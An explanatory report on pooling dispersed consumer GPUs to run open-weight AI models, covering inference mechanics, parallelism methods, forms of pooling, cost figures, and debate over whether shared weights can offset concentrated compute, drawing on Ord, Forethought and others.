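# Pooling dispersed computing power to run open-weight AI models as a counterweight to concentrated compute

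## What running an open-weight model takes, and four ways to pool the hardware

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output, and a large language model has billions of them. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such releases from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that publication is irreversible because people can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely.

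Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, needs specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a few companies own most of the powerful ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of more than $400 billion for the data-centre spending of the five largest technology companies in 2025. Many smaller owners also have GPUs, in gaming PCs, university labs and company server rooms. One proposed answer to the concentration is for these owners to pool their hardware and run open-weight models together. How far pooling could go depends heavily on how a language model uses a chip.

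### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Producing each token takes one pass through all the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The model cannot start on a token before it has finished the previous one, because each token depends on those before it.

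Serving software stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in each request so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, though "context store" is a plainer name. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, treats inference with this store as two different tasks. In the prompt phase, the chip processes the entire prompt at once and fills the store. In the generation phase, it produces one token per pass, reading from the store and adding to it each time.

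Three properties of a chip matter here: how many gigabytes its own fast memory can hold (memory capacity), how many gigabytes per second it can move from that memory to its arithmetic units (memory bandwidth), and how fast those units calculate (arithmetic speed). In the prompt phase, the chip uses each weight it fetches for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In the generation phase, it has to fetch the weights again for each new token, so bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

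Measurements on ordinary machines support this. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, ran the same models on an Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card and on a MacBook Pro. The card had 2.1 times the laptop's memory bandwidth and 8.5 times its arithmetic speed. On average, it generated text 2.15 times as fast and processed prompts 7.2 times as fast. They also found that dividing bandwidth by the bytes each token requires, with a correction factor fitted for each machine, predicts generation speed well enough for rough estimates. For models left out of the fitting, the average error was 13 to 14 percent on two Apple computers and 36 percent on the gaming card, where they had only two such models to test.

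### A worked example on one home card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its generation, has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of up to 1.8 terabytes per second. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) gives its price as $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for an H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. According to Patel and Singh, its context store takes another 537 MB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens.

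For a single user, the card must move about 16.5 GB per token, so at 1,800 GB per second it can generate at most 109 tokens per second.

Most of that traffic is the weights, which are the same for every request. With batching, the card processes several requests in one pass, fetching the weights once for all of them and adding only each request's own store. How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time for a pass as the size of the weights plus all the stores, divided by the bandwidth. For Llama 3 8B on the RTX 5090, this formula gives the following results.

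| Requests at once | Memory in use | Time per pass | Speed of each answer | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 9.2 ms | 109 tokens/s | 109 tokens/s |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 11.3 ms | 89 tokens/s | 709 tokens/s |
| 16 | 24.6 GB | 13.7 ms | 73 tokens/s | 1,171 tokens/s |
| 29 | 31.6 GB | 17.5 ms | 57 tokens/s | 1,653 tokens/s |

In the last two columns, throughput, the total number of tokens per second over all requests, rises fifteenfold from the top row to the bottom, while each user's tokens slow to roughly half their original speed. This increases latency, the delay before an answer arrives. A thirtieth request would not fit in memory. Long conversations also use up memory. At 128,000 tokens, the store for a model of this shape grows to 17.2 GB, and one such conversation no longer fits beside the weights.

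These figures are calculated ceilings that real systems fall short of, but the pattern holds in practice. Knoop and Holtmann ran a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an RTX 5090. With 16 simultaneous requests, the card produced 889 tokens per second in total, or 57 for each user. With 64 requests, it produced 1,683 in total but only 28 for each user, and the wait for the first token grew from 116 to 412 milliseconds. Operators of large fleets have far more requests to combine, so they use much larger batches.

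Owners of small cards can also store each weight with fewer bits. Google lists its open-weight Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, at 69.9 GB of memory with 16 bits per weight and 17.5 GB with 4 bits, which is small enough for a home card. Generation is also faster because the card reads less data per token. However, compression makes the model slightly worse. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, 4-bit compression lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.1 percent.

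Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B activates 4 billion parameters per token, but all 26 billion have to be in memory because the next token may need a different part. Such a model therefore needs as much memory capacity as its full size suggests, but much less bandwidth. When Qiu and colleagues based their predictions on the full size instead of the active part, the average error rose to between 49 and 55 percent.

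BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, needs over 340 GB of memory at 16 bits. Even compressed to 4 bits, it would need nearly 90 GB, far more than any gaming card holds. To run models of that size, a pool has to divide the work among machines.

### Three ways to share the work

The simplest arrangement puts a complete copy of the model on every machine, or node, and sends each request to one of them. The nodes exchange no data with each other. Only the prompt and the answer cross the internet, at a few kilobytes per thousand tokens. Throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so a thousand cards that each produce 1,000 tokens per second together produce about a million, as long as there are enough requests to keep them busy. Adding nodes doesn't make any single answer faster, and every node needs enough memory for the whole model.

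Splitting the model by layers, or pipeline parallelism, lets a pool run a model that no single member could hold in memory. One machine might hold the first twenty layers and another the next twenty, with each passing its activations to the next. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the data crossing each boundary at about 100 kilobytes per step, sent from one machine to only one other. Ordinary internet connections can carry that, although home links of 20 to 500 megabits per second make it slow. But while one machine computes its layers for a given token, the others can do nothing for that request, and every token has to cross every link. Splitting by layers therefore does not produce an answer faster than a single machine with enough memory would. Operators can use the waiting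 time to process other people's requests.

The remaining option is to split each layer across several chips, called tensor parallelism. Every chip holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes its share of the result, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. The chips' bandwidths add up for a single request, so each answer is generated faster. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates a minimum time per token of about 2.5 milliseconds for a 30-billion-parameter model running on 16 of Google's TPU chips with four requests at a time. At the bandwidth of one such chip, the minimum would be about 40 milliseconds.

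Tensor parallelism needs data-centre links because the chips must exchange data at every layer of every pass. Suppose a message takes 20 milliseconds to cross the internet and the model has 80 layers with one exchange each. The chips would spend 1.6 seconds per token waiting for messages, in addition to the time spent on arithmetic. More bandwidth would not help, because the delay comes from the travel time of each message rather than the volume of data. Four machines that split the same model by layers would wait around 80 milliseconds per token. *FlexPipe* (2025), a paper on serving models from scattered GPUs, lists NVLink (Nvidia's direct connection between chips) and InfiniBand (a fast network for data centres) as the links that tensor parallelism depends on.

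Even within one machine, a second card can add much less than its full capacity, or reduce throughput. Knoop and Holtmann split models across pairs of gaming cards and found that, on 8,000-token prompts, the second card raised throughput by 14 to 57 percent, compared with 100 percent under perfect scaling. With 64 requests of about 2,000 tokens each, two RTX 5090s had lower throughput than one, at 1,492 tokens per second versus 1,683. Knoop and Holtmann attributed the drop to coordination overhead between the cards.

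The methods can also be combined. BloomBee, a system by Chen and colleagues, splits a model by layers between sites and can also split each layer across the GPUs within a site.

### Four forms of pool

The ways of dividing the work do not determine who owns the machines or why the owners take part. Existing and proposed pools take four main forms.

In volunteer computing, people donate idle time on their own machines to a shared project, such as Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold. The organisers decide what to compute, and their server sends each machine a piece of work and collects the result. Contributors are not paid. Many projects keep a public tally of points, and the only other reward is the project's success. Owners can leave at any moment, usually just by switching off the computer.

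A decentralized inference network links independently owned machines over the internet specifically to answer requests to AI models. Software assigns most of the work to machines. In Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), an early network of this kind, each machine that joins takes on the block of layers where the network has the least capacity, and each request goes through the chain of machines expected to take the least total time. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system that first allocates layers to machines, then picks a chain for each request using live measurements of delay. Petals relied on volunteers, so it also counts as volunteer computing, while other networks pay the people who run nodes, often in a cryptocurrency.

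On a GPU marketplace, chip owners rent out capacity to strangers. The owners range from individuals with a few gaming cards to small data centres. The platform matches them with renters and takes a fee from the rent, which is usually charged by the hour. The renter decides what runs on the machine. Knoop and Holtmann rented all the cards for their experiments on Vast.ai, one such marketplace, and Chen and colleagues use $0.56 per GPU per hour as a typical price on these services. A marketplace only becomes a pool for running a particular model when somebody rents many machines and organises them, so whoever pays for the machines controls the pool.

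A compute cooperative is a pool that its members own and govern. Members might connect machines they already have or put up money for a shared cluster, much as farmers jointly own a combine harvester. They get computing time in return for their contributions, and they or managers they appoint set the rules for dividing it.

The way a pool is owned limits how its machines can be connected, but doesn't fully determine it. Volunteers' machines sit in separate homes, so a volunteer pool can do little besides run a whole copy of a model on each machine or give different machines different layers. A cooperative that buys a rack of data-centre chips can split individual layers across them, as a large company does. So can someone who rents a machine with eight linked GPUs on a marketplace. Both would still have far fewer chips than a large company.

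### What "matching" could mean

Whether a pool can match a concentrated actor, meaning one company or state with many AI chips in data centres, depends on the comparison. At least four comparisons are possible, and each assumes that both sides run the same weights.

Total tokens is the most natural of these measures for a pool, because throughput adds up across machines that don't need to coordinate closely. It is also the right measure for work that no one is waiting on. Chen and colleagues explicitly aim for throughput rather than latency, for jobs such as processing large sets of documents overnight or captioning a photo collection.

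Adding machines does not automatically speed up a single answer. That speed depends on the wait for the first token and the rate at which the rest follow. A few years ago, people considered a model fast enough if it kept up with human reading speed, about 10 tokens per second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. A gaming card running a small model easily exceeds that rate. But a model that works through a problem at length before answering needs to be faster, because at 10 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens of working would take nearly three hours.

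Cost per token depends at least as much on how busy the hardware is as on the hardware itself. *A Concurrency-Aware Methodology for LLM Infrastructure Cost Estimation* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, cost $15.25 per million tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second on the same H100 hardware. The same holds for a pool. An RTX 5090 rented at $0.56 an hour costs about 9 cents per million tokens at the 1,683 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured, and 92 cents at a tenth of that load.

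The cost of running a model also depends on whether the price of the card is included. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that electricity costs $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens on gaming cards at American prices, and that spreading the price of the card over two years adds $0.01 to $0.05. Someone who bought the card for games might reasonably count only the electricity, but a network that has to pay its contributors cannot. These estimates are for small models on heavily used cards, so they do not apply to a large model split across several homes.

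Reliability is the share of requests that come back complete, on time and correct. A data centre operator controls its own machines and can keep spares, but a pool has to be designed for members that disappear in the middle of an answer. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of the activations it has sent to each machine. If a machine goes offline, the user's computer sends them again to another machine that holds the same layers. This recovers from a lost machine with some delay, but it doesn't protect against a machine that stays online and returns wrong numbers.

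## The view that ordinary owners together can match the giants

Most supporters of pooling small owners' hardware want to depend less on the companies that run the large fleets. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described the choice as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs" (a yeoman was a farmer who owned the land he worked). In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that only open weights let users own their AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let people use their models for a time, under rules the companies set.

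Alexander is neutral about open weights, partly because criminals can use them too, and he doubts that they will last. He does not advocate pools either. He also points out that people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had made a more political argument three years earlier. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to proposals to license the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that a pen or a computer won't. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would keep full access, so they could retrain the model, study its internals and use it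 to build the next one faster, which would increase their lead. Howard feared a return to feudalism in which "the most valuable commodity, compute, is owned by an elite few".

In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites this episode in warning of a "permissioned frontier" (Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*), although he wants a well-funded research commons rather than a pool of household machines.

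All three writers focus mainly on access to models. But a copy of the weights gives little independence to someone who has to rent chips from the same few companies to run it. Alexander mentions that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. This suggests that firms that sell or rent out chips don't expect open models to hurt them.

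The makers of pooling software also want independence in hardware. Mesh LLM, a free program, joins its members' computers into one service for running open models. McKelvey (2026) writes in *Mesh LLM* that customers of a large provider give up control over when the model changes, where their data goes and which machines do the work, while many businesses have GPUs "in offices, in closets, under desks". Mic Neale, one of the program's developers, gave similar reasons in a recorded talk, Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*. He had met people curious about open models whose laptops had 4 GB of memory, too little to run anything useful, and he wondered whether he could lend them the idle machines in his house.

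### The argument in five premises

No single advocate sets out the whole case, but their arguments fit together roughly like this:

1. Hundreds of millions of capable chips sit idle for much of the day.
2. Running a model takes less coordination between machines than training one.
3. Good scheduling can hide much of the delay that slow internet links cause.
4. Owners have already paid for the hardware, so using it costs little more than electricity.
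5. Open-weight models of a given ability keep getting smaller, so more of these machines can run them.

In *Parallax*, Chris Tong and colleagues call the world's idle GPUs a "massive untapped resource" and argue that using even part of it would make AI services much more affordable. Eigen Labs, which runs Darkbloom, a paid network of idle Macs, counts more than 100 million suitable Apple machines sold since 2020 and says that each is idle for 18 hours a day on average. In May 2026, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted a much broader estimate that the world's AI-capable phones and PCs can do two to three times as many calculations per second as all its data-centre AI chips. He asked whether his figures were about right, and Neale, who charted them in his slides, called the chart "very crude".

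Chen and colleagues, who developed BloomBee, also count underused GPUs in cloud data centres as spare capacity. A network could use these GPUs, but they often belong to the companies that the pool's members want to stop depending on.

During training, all the machines adjust one set of weights and must keep exchanging corrections so that their copies don't diverge. During inference the weights stay fixed, so machines with full copies of a model don't need to communicate while they work, as *Parallax* notes.

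In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, argues that dispersed owners can train models too, citing recent training runs on independently owned computers. If he is right, inference with full copies of a model should be easier still, but inference with a model whose layers are split among several homes may not be. Computers training a model can exchange corrections at long intervals because nobody is waiting for a reply, whereas those running a split model can't delay their exchanges because a user is waiting.

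Chen and colleagues describe techniques that "reduce or hide" the cost of communication over slow links. The hiding works by overlapping tasks. Suppose a home card needs 40 milliseconds to run its layers for a group of requests and another 60 to send the results to the next machine. If the card waits for the transfer to finish, each group takes 100 milliseconds. In BloomBee, the card instead moves its results to the computer's main memory, to be sent from there while it starts on the next group. Once every machine in the chain has work, a new group finishes every 60 milliseconds, the longer of the two times, and the card sits idle for less time. This raises throughput but doesn't speed up any single answer.

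Tong and colleagues rely more on routing, with a scheduler that keeps each chain of machines inside one region and as short as possible. Mesh LLM can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses perhaps eight tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are good, one trip along the chain yields several tokens. The BloomBee and Parallax teams both report improvements over earlier decentralized systems such as Petals, not over a data centre.

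Scheduling can also compensate for owners who switch off their computers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose keeping copies of each model on several home machines. If three machines are each available 90 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are unavailable 0.1 percent of the time. They add that real failures are correlated, so a network should publish measured reliability rather than rely on this calculation.

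Darkbloom argues that several companies take a margin between the chip maker and the model's user, while a Mac owner has already paid for the machine and mostly has to cover electricity. It charges $0.165 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B, half of what it says is the typical price. Brukhman estimates that maintaining the building and cooling accounts for around half the cost of owning a data centre, and says that devices at home don't incur the cooling costs.

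Lin and Zhang estimate an owner's earnings on BeeNet, a live network that pays in service credits worth about $0.056 per million output tokens. They assume a 350-watt card and electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. If the card handles one request at a time and produces 100 tokens per second, electricity costs $0.078 per million tokens and the owner loses money. If it handles many requests at once and reaches 400 tokens per second, electricity costs $0.019. On these assumptions, the card breaks even at about 139 tokens per second, and running at 400 tokens per second all day would earn about $1.26 after electricity. Many households pay at least twice as much for power, which would at least double the break-even speed. Lin and Zhang conclude that an owner's income depends less on the card than on whether the network can keep it busy.

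**Smaller models.** Advocates mostly assume this premise without arguing for it at length. Lin and Zhang expect home graphics cards to handle a wider range of jobs as open models and compression improve. Brukhman points to Apple's M5 laptops, which he says can already run and adapt serious models. He also expects demand to shift towards specialised models for fields such as biology and mathematics, which need less computing power to build.

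Mesh LLM can also send one question to several small models on different machines, compare the answers and pass the disagreements to a stronger model. Neale says this works over any distance, whereas splitting a large model works well on an office network but slows down a lot between states. It is less certain that several small models can stand in for a large one. *Buzz*, a post about sharing computing power through Mesh LLM on the engineering blog of the payments company Block, warns that adding more models doesn't automatically give a better answer.

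### Matching the giants, or just being useful

Brukhman believes that pools can match or exceed the largest fleets. In his Fair Observer column he predicts a swarm of laptops, phones and servers with more computing power than any single data centre. He also thinks the swarm would be harder to stop: "A data center can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized." Howard similarly wrote in 2023 that the world used more computing power for games than for AI, and that gamers could install a small program to help train open models. His comparison predates the data-centre spending of the past three years.

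Brukhman supports his prediction with history. IBM believed that serious computing belonged on mainframes until the personal computer arrived, and he sees the internet and open-source software as further cases of a dispersed challenger beating an established rival. Neale draws a looser parallel with the 1990s, when ordinary machines running Linux displaced expensive proprietary ones. But personal computers succeeded mostly because people used them individually, without pooling them. The cheap Linux machines of the 1990s became the building blocks of today's large data centres, so cheap hardware can win without its ownership staying dispersed.

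The modest version is that pools can do many useful jobs cheaply. Lin and Zhang write that an open network "need not compete head-on with large data centers from day one". They would start with models that fit on a single gaming card and with work that isn't confidential and can wait a few seconds, such as labelling data, translating documents and running the repeated tests that software developers need. Chen and colleagues also aim at offline work. The conference organiser Web Directions introduced Neale's project by saying "It's not about replacing the cloud; it's about making alternatives viable." The Buzz post compares the arrangement to neighbours sharing power tools and advises people to share only with those they trust, because a machine's owner can see whatever others send to it.

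The five premises are almost enough to support the modest conclusion, as long as somebody wants the work done. The strong conclusion also requires that owners join in very large numbers and leave their machines running, and that the pool grow faster than the companies' fleets, which are growing too.

Lin and Zhang describe a way for a pool to grow. More owners bring shorter queues and lower prices, which attract more requests. More requests let each card process fuller batches, which raises owners' income and brings in more owners. This could get a small network started, but the mechanism doesn't favour pools in particular, since a large company's cost per request also falls as its chips fill up.

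The strong version also needs a source of new open models. Brukhman observes that these are expensive to build and almost free to copy, so the companies that release them are subsidising everyone else and may stop. He notes that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row. He proposes that the network train its own models and pay contributors from the returns, using cryptocurrency to handle the payments. The strong version therefore depends on dispersed training as well as dispersed inference, while the modest version can use models that are already public.

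### Who sells pooled computing

Several of these advocates have money at stake. Eigen Labs calls its network a research initiative in EigenCloud's *Project Darkbloom*, but it sells inference to developers. Mac owners keep all the revenue during the current public trial. CoinFund invests in companies that build decentralized AI infrastructure. McKelvey wrote on the blog of iroh, which sells services around the networking software that Mesh LLM uses. Some of the Parallax team work at Gradient, which publishes the project's code, and Dong Li, one of BloomBee's developers, also works at Yotta Labs. Lin works for an AI company in Beijing. He and Zhang present BeeNet as an early example of their design, but they relied on its operator's documentation and couldn't verify how it works internally.

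Mesh LLM is free and doesn't pay contributors to its public pool, which Neale describes as a demonstration with no guarantees. Howard and Alexander were writing about open models, not promoting a network. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim wrong, but it is a reason to want independent figures for daily idle time, price savings and the like.

### What evidence could settle

All five premises can be tested against evidence. Sales records and usage data can show how many chips people own, how much memory they have and how long they sit idle. Engineers can measure how much data machines exchange during training and inference, and they can time a split model over real home connections with and without the scheduling tricks. The cost premise depends on electricity bills, the price a pool can charge and how busy it keeps each card. Researchers can check the claim about smaller models by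 giving the same tests to old and new models of equal size.

The strong version of this view also assumes that enough owners will join and stay. Past volunteer projects offer some evidence on this, but nobody can test it fully in advance. No measurement can determine how much independence is worth. Someone who shares Alexander's worry about corporate serfs might accept a slower or weaker model to own it, while someone else might reasonably prefer the better service.

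## The view that whoever owns the chips wins, even when the weights are shared

Supporters of pooling mostly see the model as the valuable part and assume that ordinary people already own the hardware. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford University, thinks value may be shifting from the model to the hardware. In his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), he argues that if a model's ability depends increasingly on the computing used for each answer, free weights are worth less to people who can't pay for that computing.

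For years developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In late 2024, employees at the leading companies told the press that going well beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and its score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing on each problem. Ord asks what would follow if most further gains came from using more computing this way. He also considers a scenario in which developers use the extra computing inside training.

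A developer pays for pre-training once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but when a model reasons for longer, whoever runs it pays the extra cost on every question. Ord concludes that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users, less dangerous in the wrong hands and less important strategically. Similarly, he says a thief who wanted to use stolen weights on the scale of a leading company would still face most of the cost.

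### What free weights save

An appendix to the essay allows a rough estimate of this. Leaving out the later stages of training, the computing a model uses over its life is about N × D + N × d × I, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord suggests a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. A user who gets the weights for free avoids the computing in the first term, N × D, but still needs the computing in the second.

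If an organisation asks a model 10 billion questions and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, the answers total 10 trillion tokens, the same as the training data. Open weights then save it half of the total computing needed to train and run the model. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens instead, running the model takes a hundred times as much computing, and open weights save about 1 percent of the total.

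A small user who asks a million questions at 100,000 tokens each generates 100 billion tokens, still only a hundredth of the training data. That person could never have trained the model, so the shared weights remain very valuable to them. But an answer of 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as much computing as one of 1,000 tokens. At the 57 tokens per second that each user got from Knoop and Holtmann's busy gaming card, the longer answer takes 29 minutes and the shorter one 18 seconds.

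### A hundredfold gap on the same weights

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of scaling:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this formula, using ten times as much computing per answer improves a model about as much as using five times as much in pre-training, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from earlier research, and he warns against relying too heavily on such formulas. In his example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations and then uses 10,000 times the normal computing per answer. The formula adds 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ calculations.

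The formula also shows that users fare worse when a model improves through inference instead of pre-training. Ord estimates that using ten times the computing for pre-training makes a model about three times as expensive to run, because the model is larger. Getting the same improvement from inference alone would take about 27 times the computing per answer.

Suppose a pool and a company run identical weights. The pool has enough computing power for 1,000 ordinary answers an hour, and the company has a hundred times as much. Either can use more computing power on each answer by producing fewer answers.

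| Computing per answer | Equivalent increase in pre-training | Pool, answers per hour | Company, answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10× | 5× | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100× | 25× | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000× | 126× | 1 | 100 |

If the company and the pool both use the ordinary amount of computing per answer, the company produces a hundred times as many answers of the same quality. It could instead match the pool's 1,000 answers an hour and use a hundred times more computing on each. Those answers would be as good as ones from a model with 25 times more pre-training compute, assuming an exponent of 0.7. With an exponent of 0.5 the figure would be 10 times, and with 1 it would be 100. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so a 25-fold advantage is worth about two years of growth at that pace.

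The pool has the same choice. It can answer ten questions an hour, using a hundred times the usual computing on each, and those answers will be as good as the company's. A research group with one important question a day would lose no quality by using the pool, but a software business with thousands of hard questions an hour would have to accept worse answers or wait.

All of this assumes that each side can spread the extra work over its machines, for instance by making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. A single long chain of reasoning can't be spread that way, because each token depends on the ones before it. For such work, the company's extra chips mostly let it run more chains.

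If Ord is right, the company can do less too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies of it. If the model needs a hundred times more computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Ord expects this to soften the immediate effect of the first human-level systems, which might initially cost more than human workers. The company would have less AI labour than it had hoped for, but still a hundred times more than the pool.

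Go offers an unusually clean comparison of the same weights run with different amounts of computing. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, combines a neural network with a search that uses the network repeatedly to look many moves ahead. Ord reports that the finished program had an estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so the weights alone played at a professional level. The computing used for search added more than 2,000 points, enough to win practically every game. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, which make it much better suited to this kind of search than most office work.

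### A milder version eight months later

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, published a revised version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord now writes that heavier use of inference would "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models, a qualifier missing from the February essay. He also calls them less valuable to users, rather than "much less valuable" as before. He still expects them to matter less strategically overall.

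The report omits the 0.7 formula. Ord writes instead that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. This is the range he used before, since half an order of magnitude is about threefold, but he now adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He also moves the point at which pre-training might stall from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

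The report adds an exception for misuse, because someone who steals a model to get a few pieces of information, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run it at scale. If using more computing power per answer improves performance, more models become good enough for that purpose. Ord extends the exception to open weights. By the same reasoning, a well-meaning pool might be able to answer a few hard questions, as in the bottom row of the table.

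Even so, the report contains the plainest statement of the view. Ord writes that if gains come from inference, "it matters less who has the model weights and more who obtains inference compute".

### From more chips to more power

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar position by considering national security. They reason that a collection of capable AI agents working without rest rivals a skilled workforce, so whoever has chips can turn capital into labour. A country's power would then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If two countries have the same model, the one with more chips can run more AI workers. The top row of the table applies this argument to a pool and a company.

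Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat like uranium, by tracking where the chips are and stopping smugglers from supplying terrorists and small hostile states. A weaker actor with few chips could do less with whatever model it obtained. But they also want developers to guard the weights of the most powerful models, and they count open-weight AI among the things that make misuse easier. These worries fit Ord's exception, since an attacker may need only a few answers.

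Forethought, the research organisation that published Ord's essay, makes the political version of the argument in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy could remove that dependence. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if the systems use as little computing as a human brain for the same work. A few executives or officials who alone controlled such a workforce could build weapons in secret, break into military systems or outmanoeuvre their opponents in ordinary politics.

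Forethought expects access to narrow in several ways. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company that automates its own research may pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the leading projects into one. Inside a project, leaders could withhold the most dangerous abilities from staff on security grounds, or replace the staff with AI. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same abilities, people could keep each other in check and a small group would find it hard to take over.

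Most of this concerns exclusive access to the best models, which openly releasing a model would end for that model. An appendix also applies the recommended rules against misuse to cases where many people have access to a model but the computing needed to get the best out of it is "highly concentrated". It further recommends that no small group of executives have much stronger AI research abilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing. On this account, concentrated computing remains a source of dangerous advantage even when a model's weights are open.

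How much shared weights help depends on how good the released model is. Forethought points out that companies already use new models internally for months before the public gets them, and that this delay could amount to a very large gap if AI speeds up its own development. A pool running last year's open model would face a company with better weights as well as more chips.

### A premise the other side needs

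Ord's claim that operators can spread inference over many locations much more easily than training also helps the case for pooling. Training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one data centre. He infers that companies would no longer need such enormous power supplies at a single site, and that governments would find it harder to track leading models by watching the largest data centres. In the GovAI report he adds that more companies could supply inference, which would weaken export controls on chips and rules requiring chip suppliers to check who their customers are.

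He also expects room for smaller competitors. When nearly all the cost is in training, a company with many customers can spread that cost across them and undercut everyone else, so a few firms end up with the market. Having many customers helps less when each answer is expensive to produce. Forethought's essay says only that this would "perhaps" help smaller players, and leaves open whether a small operator can produce each answer as cheaply as a large one.

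A company can run inference in twenty cities and still own all the chips. Ord is also comparing inference with training and discusses data centres, so his claim doesn't show that a large model runs well when its layers are split across different homes. It does remove one objection to pools, that useful AI work must happen in one building.

### What would have to be false

The view weakens if extra computing stops improving answers early. If the gains end at a hundred times the usual computing, the pool in the example can produce ten of the best possible answers an hour, and the company's only advantage is that it produces more of them. Ord calls such plateaus the main limitation on inference scaling, though he says that companies are quickly finding ways past them. He cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computing as the smallest OpenAI reasoning model. Getting past a plateau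 takes research, and a company might keep the resulting methods private even after releasing the weights. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a paper on rules for AI systems that act on their own, describes the scaling laws for inference as "far less established" than those for training. The gains vary with the model, the method and the difficulty of the task.

In the other scenario in Ord's essay, developers move the gains back into the weights. A developer lets a model work at great length on many problems, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned to play this way. If the method worked for language models and someone released the result, every home user would benefit from computation the developer had done once. In October 2025 Ord wrote that the lack of any visible success with language models should make people cautious about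 the idea.

Some answers also need to be computed only once. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* notes that one system can store the results of its inference for another to use later. Once a mathematical proof or a software fix is public, others can use it at almost no cost. Owners who shared such results would not each have to match the company's spending, although sharing doesn't help with questions that are private or new.

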